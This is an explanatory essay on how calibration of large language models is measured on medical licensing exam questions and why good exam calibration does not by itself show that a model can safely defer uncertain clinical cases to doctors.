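# What Exam-Question Calibration Tells Us About Safe Clinical Deployment of AI Models

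## What calibration means and what is inferred from it

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence attached to a set of answers and the share of those answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. Meteorologists had a way of scoring probability forecasts by 1950, and medical statisticians check risk calculators for heart disease and cancer in a similar way. In the last few years, researchers have also studied the calibration of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on medical questions. They mostly use exam questions, which come with an official answer and cost almost nothing to mark. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous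 five years and found that 60% tested their models on public question sets built from medical exams.

Calibration matters in practice because a clinic could let a model decide the cases on which its confidence is high and pass the others to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that doctors should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, drew the same conclusion from exam questions, suggesting that well-calibrated scores could trigger human review, or prompt the model to withhold its answer, when confidence drops below a safety limit. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering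 Medical Questions*, observed that passing grades on board exams are building trust in these models as medical assistants. The hope that deferral will work is reasonable, but it rests on several assumptions, and a good calibration result on an exam bears directly on only one of them.

### What an exam question looks like

A typical question on a medical licensing exam has a short written case (the vignette), a question about it, and a list of options with one official answer. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' guide for question writers (NBME, 2021) gives an example. A 32-year-old man has had four days of worsening weakness in his limbs, and he had a respiratory infection ten days ago. Both sides of his face are weak, his reflexes are absent and his sensation is intact. The candidate has to choose the most likely diagnosis from five options. The answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome,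 in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other four options, including polio, are less likely but not absurd. According to the guide, experts should agree that they are less likely.

A question writer has put a lot of work into this case before the candidate sees it. The guide tells writers to include every relevant fact, to prefer common or potentially catastrophic problems to rare ones, and to have patients tell the truth. It also advises care in basing cases on real patients, because they are complicated and their findings often include red herrings.

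A comparison in the same guide, based on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), gives some idea of how much the preparation matters. Students saw one item on kidney disease in children as a bare question, a short case, and a longer case, all with the same options and the same right answer. The short case used the medical term ascites, while the longer one described a swollen belly with a fluid wave. Of the top fifth of students, 98% or 99% answered correctly each time. In the bottom fifth, the share fell from 90% on the bare question to 82% on the short case and 66% on the longer one.

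Exams also give no credit for deferring, which is what a clinic would want an uncertain model to do. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Formats & Questions* advises candidates to guess when unsure, because a blank counts as wrong.

Many of the questions used in calibration research come from two collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled MedQA from professional board exams in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). It has 12,723 questions in English, and the best system at the time answered 36.7% of them correctly. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, some of which don't involve a patient. For example, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) includes a MedMCQA question that asks which ultrasound finding has the strongest association with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes. Calibration on MedMCQA is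 therefore partly calibration on factual recall.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know whether the model answered each question correctly and how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence may be *stated confidence* (the number the model gives when asked how sure it is), *token probability* (the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer) or *sample consistency* (how often the model gives the same answer when the researcher repeats the question). Calibration is calculated the same way for all three, but the results can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated on its token probabilities and poorly calibrated on its stated confidence. A study therefore has to specify which measure it used.

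Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into confidence bands, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers there. A plot of accuracy against confidence, band by band, is a reliability diagram. With perfect calibration the points lie on the diagonal; points below it show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap, weighted by how many answers each band holds:

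$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, and $n$ is the number of answers altogether.

The Brier score does without bands. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

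A lower score is better, and on average only the true probabilities achieve the minimum. ECE lacks this property. A model that assigns its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer gets an ECE of about zero, even though that confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be correct.

Telling answers apart is a separate property, discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the model attaches. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

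$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}^{+} > \hat{p}^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{p}^{+} = \hat{p}^{-})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUROC, but following the new estimates would mean advising against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

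The ovarian model also shows calibration in its older medical sense, where the number is the probability that a patient has a disease. A language model's confidence on an exam question is the probability that its chosen answer is right, which is less informative. An 80% confidence in "viral infection" doesn't show how the remaining 20% is divided among other diagnoses, and a clinician would want to know how much of it belongs to meningitis.

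Poor calibration also does damage in older kinds of clinical risk prediction. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. The calculator with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the other.

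### A worked example on 100 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 exam questions and each gets 90 right. Model A gives 90% confidence on every question. Model B gives 100% confidence on 80 questions and gets them all right, then gives 50% confidence on the other 20 and gets ten right.

Both have an ECE of zero. A's answers all sit in one band, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.90. B's sit in two, and in each of them confidence and accuracy agree exactly. For the AUROC, count the ways of pairing a right answer with a wrong one: 90 × 10 = 900. Every one of A's pairs is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. In B's case the 80 answers at 100% beat all ten wrong answers, which makes 800 wins, and the ten right answers at 50% tie with the ten wrong ones, which makes 100 ties:

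$$\text{AUROC}_B = \frac{800 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100}{900} \approx 0.94$$

If a clinician takes over the 20 questions on which each model is least confident, B's remaining 80 answers contain no errors. A is equally confident in all its answers, so its 20 have to be picked at random. On average, those 20 include two of A's ten errors, leaving eight among the other 80, the same 10% error rate as before.

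A third model, C, shows what calibration adds. It gives the same answers as B, but with 99% confidence where B has 100%, and 95% where B has 50%. The answers keep the same order of confidence, so setting aside the 20 least confident works as well as it did for B. But a clinic that had decided in advance to set aside every answer below 90% would set aside none and keep all ten errors.

| Model | ECE (ten bands) | Brier score | AUROC | Error after setting aside the 20 least confident | Error after passing on everything below 90% |
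|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | about 10% | 10% |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0% | 10% |

(C's ECE depends on the bands. Ten bands put its 95% and 99% answers together and give 0.08; twenty bands separate them and give 0.10. Studies rarely justify their choice, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain.)

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also regard ranking as less useful for deployment than calibration. That is fair for a reader who sees a single answer marked "95%" and has nothing to rank it against, but for deferral, ranking looks more useful. C's fault can be repaired with one of the standard methods that Guo and colleagues describe, which replaces the confidence in each band with the accuracy observed there on a separate set of labelled cases. With narrow enough bands, this would turn C into B, but it would leave A unchanged.

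Among real models too, the best one for deferral or the one with the highest AUROC is not always the best calibrated. *Chinese Decision* (2026) presents three sizes of a model built for making decisions, and the largest was the best for deferral despite its higher ECE. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) found that the model with the highest AUROC on clinical questions was among the worst in calibration.

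### The inference from exam to clinic

Educational testing has long had to deal with a similar problem, since a test score has to justify a decision about a future doctor. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, set out a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that breaks the passage from test to decision into four inferences. The score must capture the performance, hold across the whole domain of the test, carry over to real life, and give a rational basis for the decision. Abundant evidence for one inference does not make up for a gap at another. Kane offered the four as examples, as *The interpretation-use argument* notes, and the chain should fit the intended use. For a model that decides some cases and defers the rest, it runs like this:

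1. The model's confidence is sound on exam questions.
2. It stays sound on real patients.
3. A rule built on it passes the right cases to clinicians.
4. The model and the clinicians together are safer than present care.

Soundness on exam questions is the easiest of these to establish. It requires a large set of marked questions, calibration and discrimination reported together, and some assurance that the model did not see the questions in training. A model that has memorised a question can be right and confident for reasons that will not apply to patients. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tests four open models on Spain's MIR medical exam, addresses this risk by reporting every measure separately for the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models had been released.

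For real patients, researchers have to measure confidence again on patient records or live cases, against a reference standard, which is whatever they use to determine the correct diagnosis. There is some evidence that exam accuracy, at least, doesn't carry over well to patient records. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the physician's assessment and plan. Meta's Llama 3 was right on 54% of the questions and 48% of the notes, while OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on 71% of the questions and 28% of the notes. On notes matched to questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4 was still right only 29% of the time.

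Those models are old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, and the notes came without a list of options, so the size of the drop is no guide to current systems. The experiment also measured accuracy, not confidence. Still, if accuracy falls that far while confidence stays the same, the model is no longer well calibrated, and the exam result would not have revealed this. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, concludes that benchmark scores reveal little about calibration on incomplete, noisy or contradictory clinical data, and that only a minority of studies report calibration at all. Boie and colleagues themselves caution that MedMCQA may not capture real-world diagnosis.

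Evaluating a deferral rule requires evidence about both the cases the model decides and the cases it defers to clinicians. For the cases the model decides, this means measuring coverage (the share of all cases it decides) and accepted-case error (the error rate among those cases), and examining the kinds of errors it makes. ECE and AUROC count every wrong answer alike, as an exam does, so a rule could score well on both even if its few confident errors were missed heart attacks. For the deferred cases, it means checking how well clinicians handle them, because deferral only helps a patient when the clinician does better than the model would have done.

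Finding out whether the whole arrangement is safer than present care requires a trial that compares patients' outcomes under the two, and monitoring afterwards. In their 2024 guidance on risk models, Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can aid decisions about surgery. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA is often high in men without cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve outcomes. It remains useful for following men already treated for prostate cancer.

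## Measuring a model's confidence on exam questions

Testing the first inference requires exam questions with known answers, a measure of the model's confidence in each of its answers, and ideally enough questions to score each specialty separately. Confidence is the hardest of these to measure well, and each of the three methods has its own drawbacks.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, though researchers word the request differently. Bentegeac and colleagues had nine models give an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in one reply. Boie and colleagues used two steps: the model first explained and chose an answer, then saw the question again with that answer and gave only a score. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12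 models to divide 100% among the four options. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) used a scale from 0 to 10.

The wording of the prompt may affect a model's stated confidence a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly in both of the last two studies. Its average confidence was 63% when it had to divide 100% among the options, which looks underconfident, and 8.9 out of 10 on the other study's scale, which looks overconfident. The studies used different questions, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to treat a calibration result as describing a model and a prompt together.

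Anyone can obtain stated confidence from any model, even through a chat window, and a clinician can read it without training. Its weakness is that it differs little between right and wrong answers. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the models mostly gave figures above 80, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. Omar and colleagues compared each model's average confidence on right and wrong answers. GPT-4o was 5.4 percentage points more confident when it was right, the largest such difference, and one small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

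Some models often answer without giving a confidence score. In the supplement to a later version of the gastroenterology study, *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, GPT-3.5's answers to 284 of 300 questions had no score. Any calibration figure for such a model describes only the few answers that included one.

### Reading the probability of the answer

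A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. When the model is about to write the letter of its answer, a researcher can read the probability it assigns to that letter. Bentegeac and colleagues compared this token probability with stated confidence for nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. Token probability had the higher AUROC for every model, ranging from about 0.7 to 0.87, against about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence.

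For GPT-4o, their figures allow a rough estimate of how the difference would affect deferral. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, about 62% of the questions score above it, and 5% of those answers are wrong. With the best cut-off for token probability, about 72% score above it, and 2% of those answers are wrong. The team chose and tested each cut-off on the same questions, which makes both methods look better than they should, but token probability still accepts more answers with fewer errors.

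This method works only if the company behind the model releases the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces did not provide them in 2024. Small technical choices can also change the answers. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found that Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, often put much of its probability on the Arabic spelling of an option letter. Counting those letters as well as the Latin ones changed Jais's chosen answer on 35% of the Arabic questions but barely affected its accuracy.

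The method has a more serious limit with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer letter, the steps it has written may already have determined the answer. A probability near 100% then reflects only the last step, not any earlier doubt. Bentegeac and colleagues consider this an open problem. Free-text diagnoses are also a problem because they have no single answer letter whose probability can be measured.

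### Asking the same question repeatedly

Sample consistency, the share of repeated runs that agree on an answer, avoids both difficulties. It also works for free text if someone decides which answers mean the same thing. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases with images, 20 times each. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. An answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80% scores 48%.

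The AUROCs were:

| Model | Stated confidence (first reply) | Share of runs that agree | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Repetition helped Gemini a lot, GPT-5 a little, and Claude not at all. With only 94 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. The method also takes 20 queries per case, and it gives high confidence to a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake all 20 times.

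The combined score also had a much lower ECE than the first stated confidence, 0.098 against 0.176 for GPT-5. Part of that improvement is probably automatic. Multiplying a stated confidence by a share of runs can lower it but never raise it, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually reduces its ECE, even if the new scores are no more useful for identifying errors.

Token probability is the best-supported measure of confidence for models that answer directly and make their probabilities available. For reasoning models, limited evidence favors asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Asking a model to state its confidence as a single number performs worst in most of these comparisons, yet the best-known study of recent commercial models used this method.

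### Six commercial models across 20 specialties

Boie and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA and asked six models all 2,000. They calculated ECE within each specialty, then averaged the results. The last column of the table is an addition, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE | ECE with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | at most 0.043 |
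| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | at most 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | at most 0.047 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | at most 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | at most 0.065 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | at most 0.049 |

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Boie and colleagues reasonably conclude that accuracy is no guide to calibration. They also warn that models from different vendors may simply use the 0–100 confidence scale differently.

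GPT-5 would have had a lower ECE than its actual 0.06 if it had stated its overall accuracy, 91.1%, as its confidence on every question. Its ECE in each specialty would then have been the distance between 91.1% and its accuracy there. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the specialties, and the average distance from a mean is never larger than the standard deviation, so its mean ECE could not have exceeded 0.043. The same calculation gives a lower ECE than the real one for all six models. The right number can only be picked after the questions are marked, but the comparison shows that a model can have a low ECE without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The study reports no AUROC, so its main results don't show whether any of the six would be good at deferral.

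The differences between specialties were larger than those between models. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for skin questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. That is a good argument for reporting specialties separately, since a pooled figure would hide the weak one. (A clinic would also have to reweight the specialties to match its own patients.)

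The threefold ratio between the ECEs for preventive medicine and skin is uncertain because ECE is biased upwards in small samples. With 100 questions and 90% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if all its answers fell in one confidence band, and about 0.04 if they were spread evenly over three. The figure for skin may be mostly noise, but the figure for preventive medicine is too high to be explained that way. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine questions may have more ambiguous answers, but they did not control for difficulty or style.

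### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

Boie and colleagues go on to say that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This does not follow, as three imaginary models show:

- A model that states 90% every time and is always right has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no errors.
- A model that states 70% every time and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. It is wrong on four questions in ten, but never at high confidence.
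- A model that states 90% every time and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, and one answer in ten is a confident error.

There is a true statement close to the one they make. If a model is overconfident in every band, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and therefore

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = (1 - \text{average confidence}) + \text{ECE} \;\geq\; \text{ECE}.$$

Such a model's error rate must be at least as high as its ECE. But this minimum includes all errors, and how many of them the model makes with high confidence depends on how its confidence is distributed across questions.

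Gemini 2.5 was wrong on 9.6% of the questions and had an expected calibration error of 0.094. If overconfidence accounts for the whole gap, its average confidence was about 99.8%, so it could have marked very few answers as doubtful. To learn how many confident errors a model makes, a reader needs the share of answers above a stated confidence threshold and the error rate among those answers.

### Better calibration without better ranking

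In the gastroenterology study, the best-calibrated model was not the best at assigning higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Naderi and colleagues tested 48 models on 300 questions from the American College of Gastroenterology's 2022 self-assessment, on which gastroenterologists and trainees averaged about 75%. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest accuracy, 82%, and the lowest ECE, 0.100, but its AUROC was 0.576, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. o1-mini had the highest AUROC, 0.626, but its ECE was 0.257.

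Two other models in the same study help explain how calibration can improve when accuracy rises but stated confidence barely changes. Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated almost the same average confidence, 8.5 and 8.6 out of 10. Llama was right on 43% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.450, while Claude was right on 74% and had an ECE of 0.122. Naderi and colleagues suspect that newer models are better calibrated because they are more accurate. In the six models they examined most closely, confidence stayed nearly level from the easiest questions to the hardest, while accuracy fell.

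The AUROCs may be somewhat too low because average confidence was between 8 and 10 on a ten-point scale, which produces many ties, and ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The researchers also think that telling the models to imitate an expert may have encouraged overconfidence. *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* (2025), a German board exam study, also found that GPT models were significantly overconfident.

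Researchers can also improve calibration deliberately, with a method called temperature scaling. Before a model's scores for the options become probabilities, the researcher divides them all by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the model's score for option $k$. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. If one of four options scores 10 points higher than each of the other three, its probability is 99.99% at a temperature of 1 and 51% at 8.7. The researcher finds the best temperature on one set of marked questions and applies it to another set.

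Mariya tried this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais, with 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic ones from a different collection. Before scaling, Qwen gave more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions and was right on only 66% of those. The scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error:

| Model and language | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Error on all questions | Error on the most confident fifth |
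|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.73 | 44% | 10% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 57% | 35% |
| Jais, English | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.60 | 63% | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.58 | 69% | 54% |

After scaling, Qwen in English has the highest ECE, even though it is the only model whose confidence is of much use. Jais in Arabic has a lower ECE, but more than half of even its most confident answers are wrong. Its ECE is low because nearly all its scaled confidences are close to 30%, which is roughly how often it is right.

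Temperature scaling can't fix this, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the model's answers. It also doesn't change the order of the questions when they are ranked by the gap between the top two scores, as Mariya ranked them. The two collections differ in subject and level, so the table is no evidence that Arabic itself is harder for the models.

Medical training can have a similar effect. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* compares Google's Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version with extra medical training, on Spain's MIR exam. MedGemma's average confidence was 4.7 points lower and its ECE was 0.026 lower, but its AUROC was practically the same, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. MedGemma was also 2.3 points less accurate. A hospital that chose it for its lower ECE would lose some accuracy without improving deferral.

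### Why abstaining never paid on the Spanish exam

The MIR decides which Spanish doctors get which specialty training posts, and unlike the American exams it penalises wrong answers. A right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores zero. This makes it a natural place to test whether a model can gain by holding back. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

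$$3p - (1 - p) = 4p - 1$$

points, which is more than zero whenever $p$ is above 25%. A candidate should therefore leave a question blank only when the chance of being right is below one in four.

The study covers 1,552 questions from eight exams and four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. The researchers could not use the models' token probabilities directly as $p$, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is always at least 25%, so under the rule a model would never leave a question blank. For each exam, they instead sorted the model's answers on the other seven into ten equal groups by confidence and used the accuracy in each group as the estimate of $p$.

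Even so, the rule never resulted in a blank answer for any model on any exam. The least confident tenth of answers was still right 29% to 47% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, the figure was 39% across all eight exams. On 100 such questions, it would gain 117 points from the 39 right answers and lose 61 from the wrong ones, scoring 56 points more than if it left them all blank.

The four models were poorly calibrated: they averaged between 91% and 99% confidence but were right on only 62% to 76% of the questions. Their confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest, well above most of the results for stated confidence. However, the exam's penalty for wrong answers was too mild for this to matter. Answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 25%, so even 100 answers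 with 61 mistakes would gain points. Few clinics would regard the same answers as a gain if they were given to patients, so a clinic's break-even point would be far higher. An exam score, even one with a penalty, therefore can't show whether a model would benefit from deferring.

### Right answers with unsound reasons

All these measures give full credit for a correct answer, however the model reached it. The Spanish study also examined the models' reasons, using published commentaries in which physicians explained why the wrong options on some of the questions were wrong. Each model gave a reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared those reasons with the physicians' on 108 questions. Among the correct answers, the share in which the model rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason was 13% for Gemma-3-27B, 15% for MedGemma, 19%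 for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Qwen3-8B.

One question describes a former smoker with lung disease and newly clubbed fingertips. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis because it "doesn't usually cause clubbing", which is an error, since fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician ruled it out because it would not cause clubbing so suddenly. A model that makes MedGemma's error would get this question right but could misjudge a patient who has fibrosis.

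Confidence gave no warning. It was about as high on the answers with unsound reasons as on the others, and for Qwen3-14B slightly higher.

The percentages are rough. No physician checked the judging model, which misread some reasons about negatively worded options and so counted too many as unsound. Each rate rests on only 60 to 79 correct answers. The reasons came from a separate run, and asking for them changed the answers, with Gemma's accuracy on these questions falling from 77% to 62%. The explanations therefore may not reflect how the model reached its answers when it wasn't asked to explain them. Even so, a false statement in an explanation will mislead a clinician who reads it.

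### Too few errors to judge by

As models improve, exams become less useful for studying their confidence. A model that gets 95% on 500 questions gives only 25 wrong answers with which to check whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

As accuracy rises, ECE is the first measure to lose most of its meaning. A model that reports 100% confidence on every question, including the 5% it gets wrong, has an ECE of 0.05, which is lower than that of any of the six models Boie and colleagues tested.

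The AUROC doesn't have this fault, but it becomes imprecise when the model makes few errors. With 25 errors, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.7 (mediocre) to 0.9 (very good). Gemini 3 Pro made about that many errors in Han and colleagues' study, and the interval around its best AUROC was 0.73 to 0.92.

The error rate among confident answers, which is the number a clinic most needs, is even less certain. Suppose 400 of the 500 answers lie above the threshold and four of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. Even if none of the 400 were wrong and the clinic's patients were exactly like the exam questions, the true rate could still be about 0.7%.

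Mistakes in the answer key make this problem worse. Two published keys compared in the Spanish study differed on 43 of 773 questions, though most of these were from the 2017 exam, which the main analysis excluded. If a key were wrong on 1% of 500 questions and the model answered those five correctly, five of its 25 apparent errors would be correct answers. The model would probably be confident in them, which would make its calibration look worse than it is.

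The obvious remedy is to use more questions. A model with 95% accuracy must answer 4,000 questions to produce 200 errors, and 40,000 to produce 200 in each of ten specialties. Boie and colleagues had about 178 errors from GPT-5, or about nine per specialty. Rephrasing existing questions is no substitute, because it adds no new clinical problems. Omar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each of 655 questions twice, which only increased the number of questions to 1,965. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but they would be less like the ordinary cases a clinic would want a model to handle.

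### Questions the model may have seen

MedQA and MedMCQA have been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of their questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Contamination can make a model's accuracy, calibration and ranking look better than they are. Boie and colleagues report no check for it.

To get around the problem, Naderi and colleagues chose questions behind a paywall, though they concede that copies may have leaked. A stronger method is to use questions newer than the model, as the Spanish study did with the 2025 exam. Accuracy was between 1.2 and 4.9 points higher on that exam than on the earlier ones, when it should have dropped if memory had inflated the earlier results. Average confidence hardly changed, and the AUROC rose by about 0.08 for the two Qwen models. These results are reassuring about the four models tested, but the exam had only 194 scored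 questions and may have been easier than usual. The results also don't show whether memory inflates the scores of larger commercial models.

Han and colleagues compared cases published before and after February 2025 and found no significant difference in accuracy. The later group had only 22 cases, so memorisation would have had to be very widespread for this comparison to detect it.

### What is known about newer models

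None of these exam studies tested a model released in 2026. The models that Omar, Naderi, Bentegeac and their colleagues used, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, were superseded long ago, so their AUROCs for stated confidence don't describe current systems. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in the second half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them too. However, a hospital that keeps its data in-house might still run one of the small open models in the Spanish study.

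*ConfidenceBench*, from the summer of 2026, tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, not specifically medical, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Models generally did better when they were larger or used more reasoning effort, and two beat the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and several models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating suitably low confidence.

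*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on a controlled set of forced-choice diagnostic cases. The model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 points, whereas studies usually find overconfidence. Its AUROC was 0.876, as good as the best token-probability result on MedQA. In an exploratory comparison of GPT models, newer or stronger ones did not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones better.

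The errors in that study clustered in moderate cases with conflicting evidence, where the model was more confident than its accuracy justified. A correction based on the overall gap would raise its confidence in every case, including those where it was already too high.

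## Testing confidence when information is missing

Exam questions contain every fact needed to answer them, so calibration on them describes a model's confidence in complete cases. A clinic also needs to know what happens to that confidence when facts are missing, because a patient's first account of an illness is usually incomplete. The patient may leave out a symptom, and nobody has done any tests yet.

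A model can be well calibrated even when facts are missing. Suppose that 40% of patients who report only stomach pain and a slight fever have food poisoning. A model that answers "food poisoning" with 40% confidence for these patients is well calibrated. It would be dangerous for the model to give the same answer with 90% confidence, as if it had all the relevant facts. Researchers have tested for this overconfidence by altering exam questions and by revealing cases gradually.

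### Removing the right answer

The simplest alteration is to remove the correct option from a question. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted this new option as correct because all the others were wrong.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence, original questions | Average confidence, altered questions | Wrong with confidence above 80%, altered questions |
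|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |

(The figures for a fifth model, LLaMA-3, can't all be right, since they include more confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell further and it made fewer than half as many confident errors. If a clinic deferred every answer at 80% confidence or below, GPT-5 would be the safer model, though its 18.6% rate of confident errors is still very high. A test that counts only abstentions can therefore rank models in the wrong order for a clinic that defers by confidence.

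A more basic flaw in the test is that the questions kept all their clinical facts. If the Guillain-Barré question lost its right option, the case would still describe Guillain-Barré syndrome, so the correct answer would be "none of these", not "insufficient information". A model that picks the nearest remaining option may be handling an odd question badly, even if it can recognize missing evidence.

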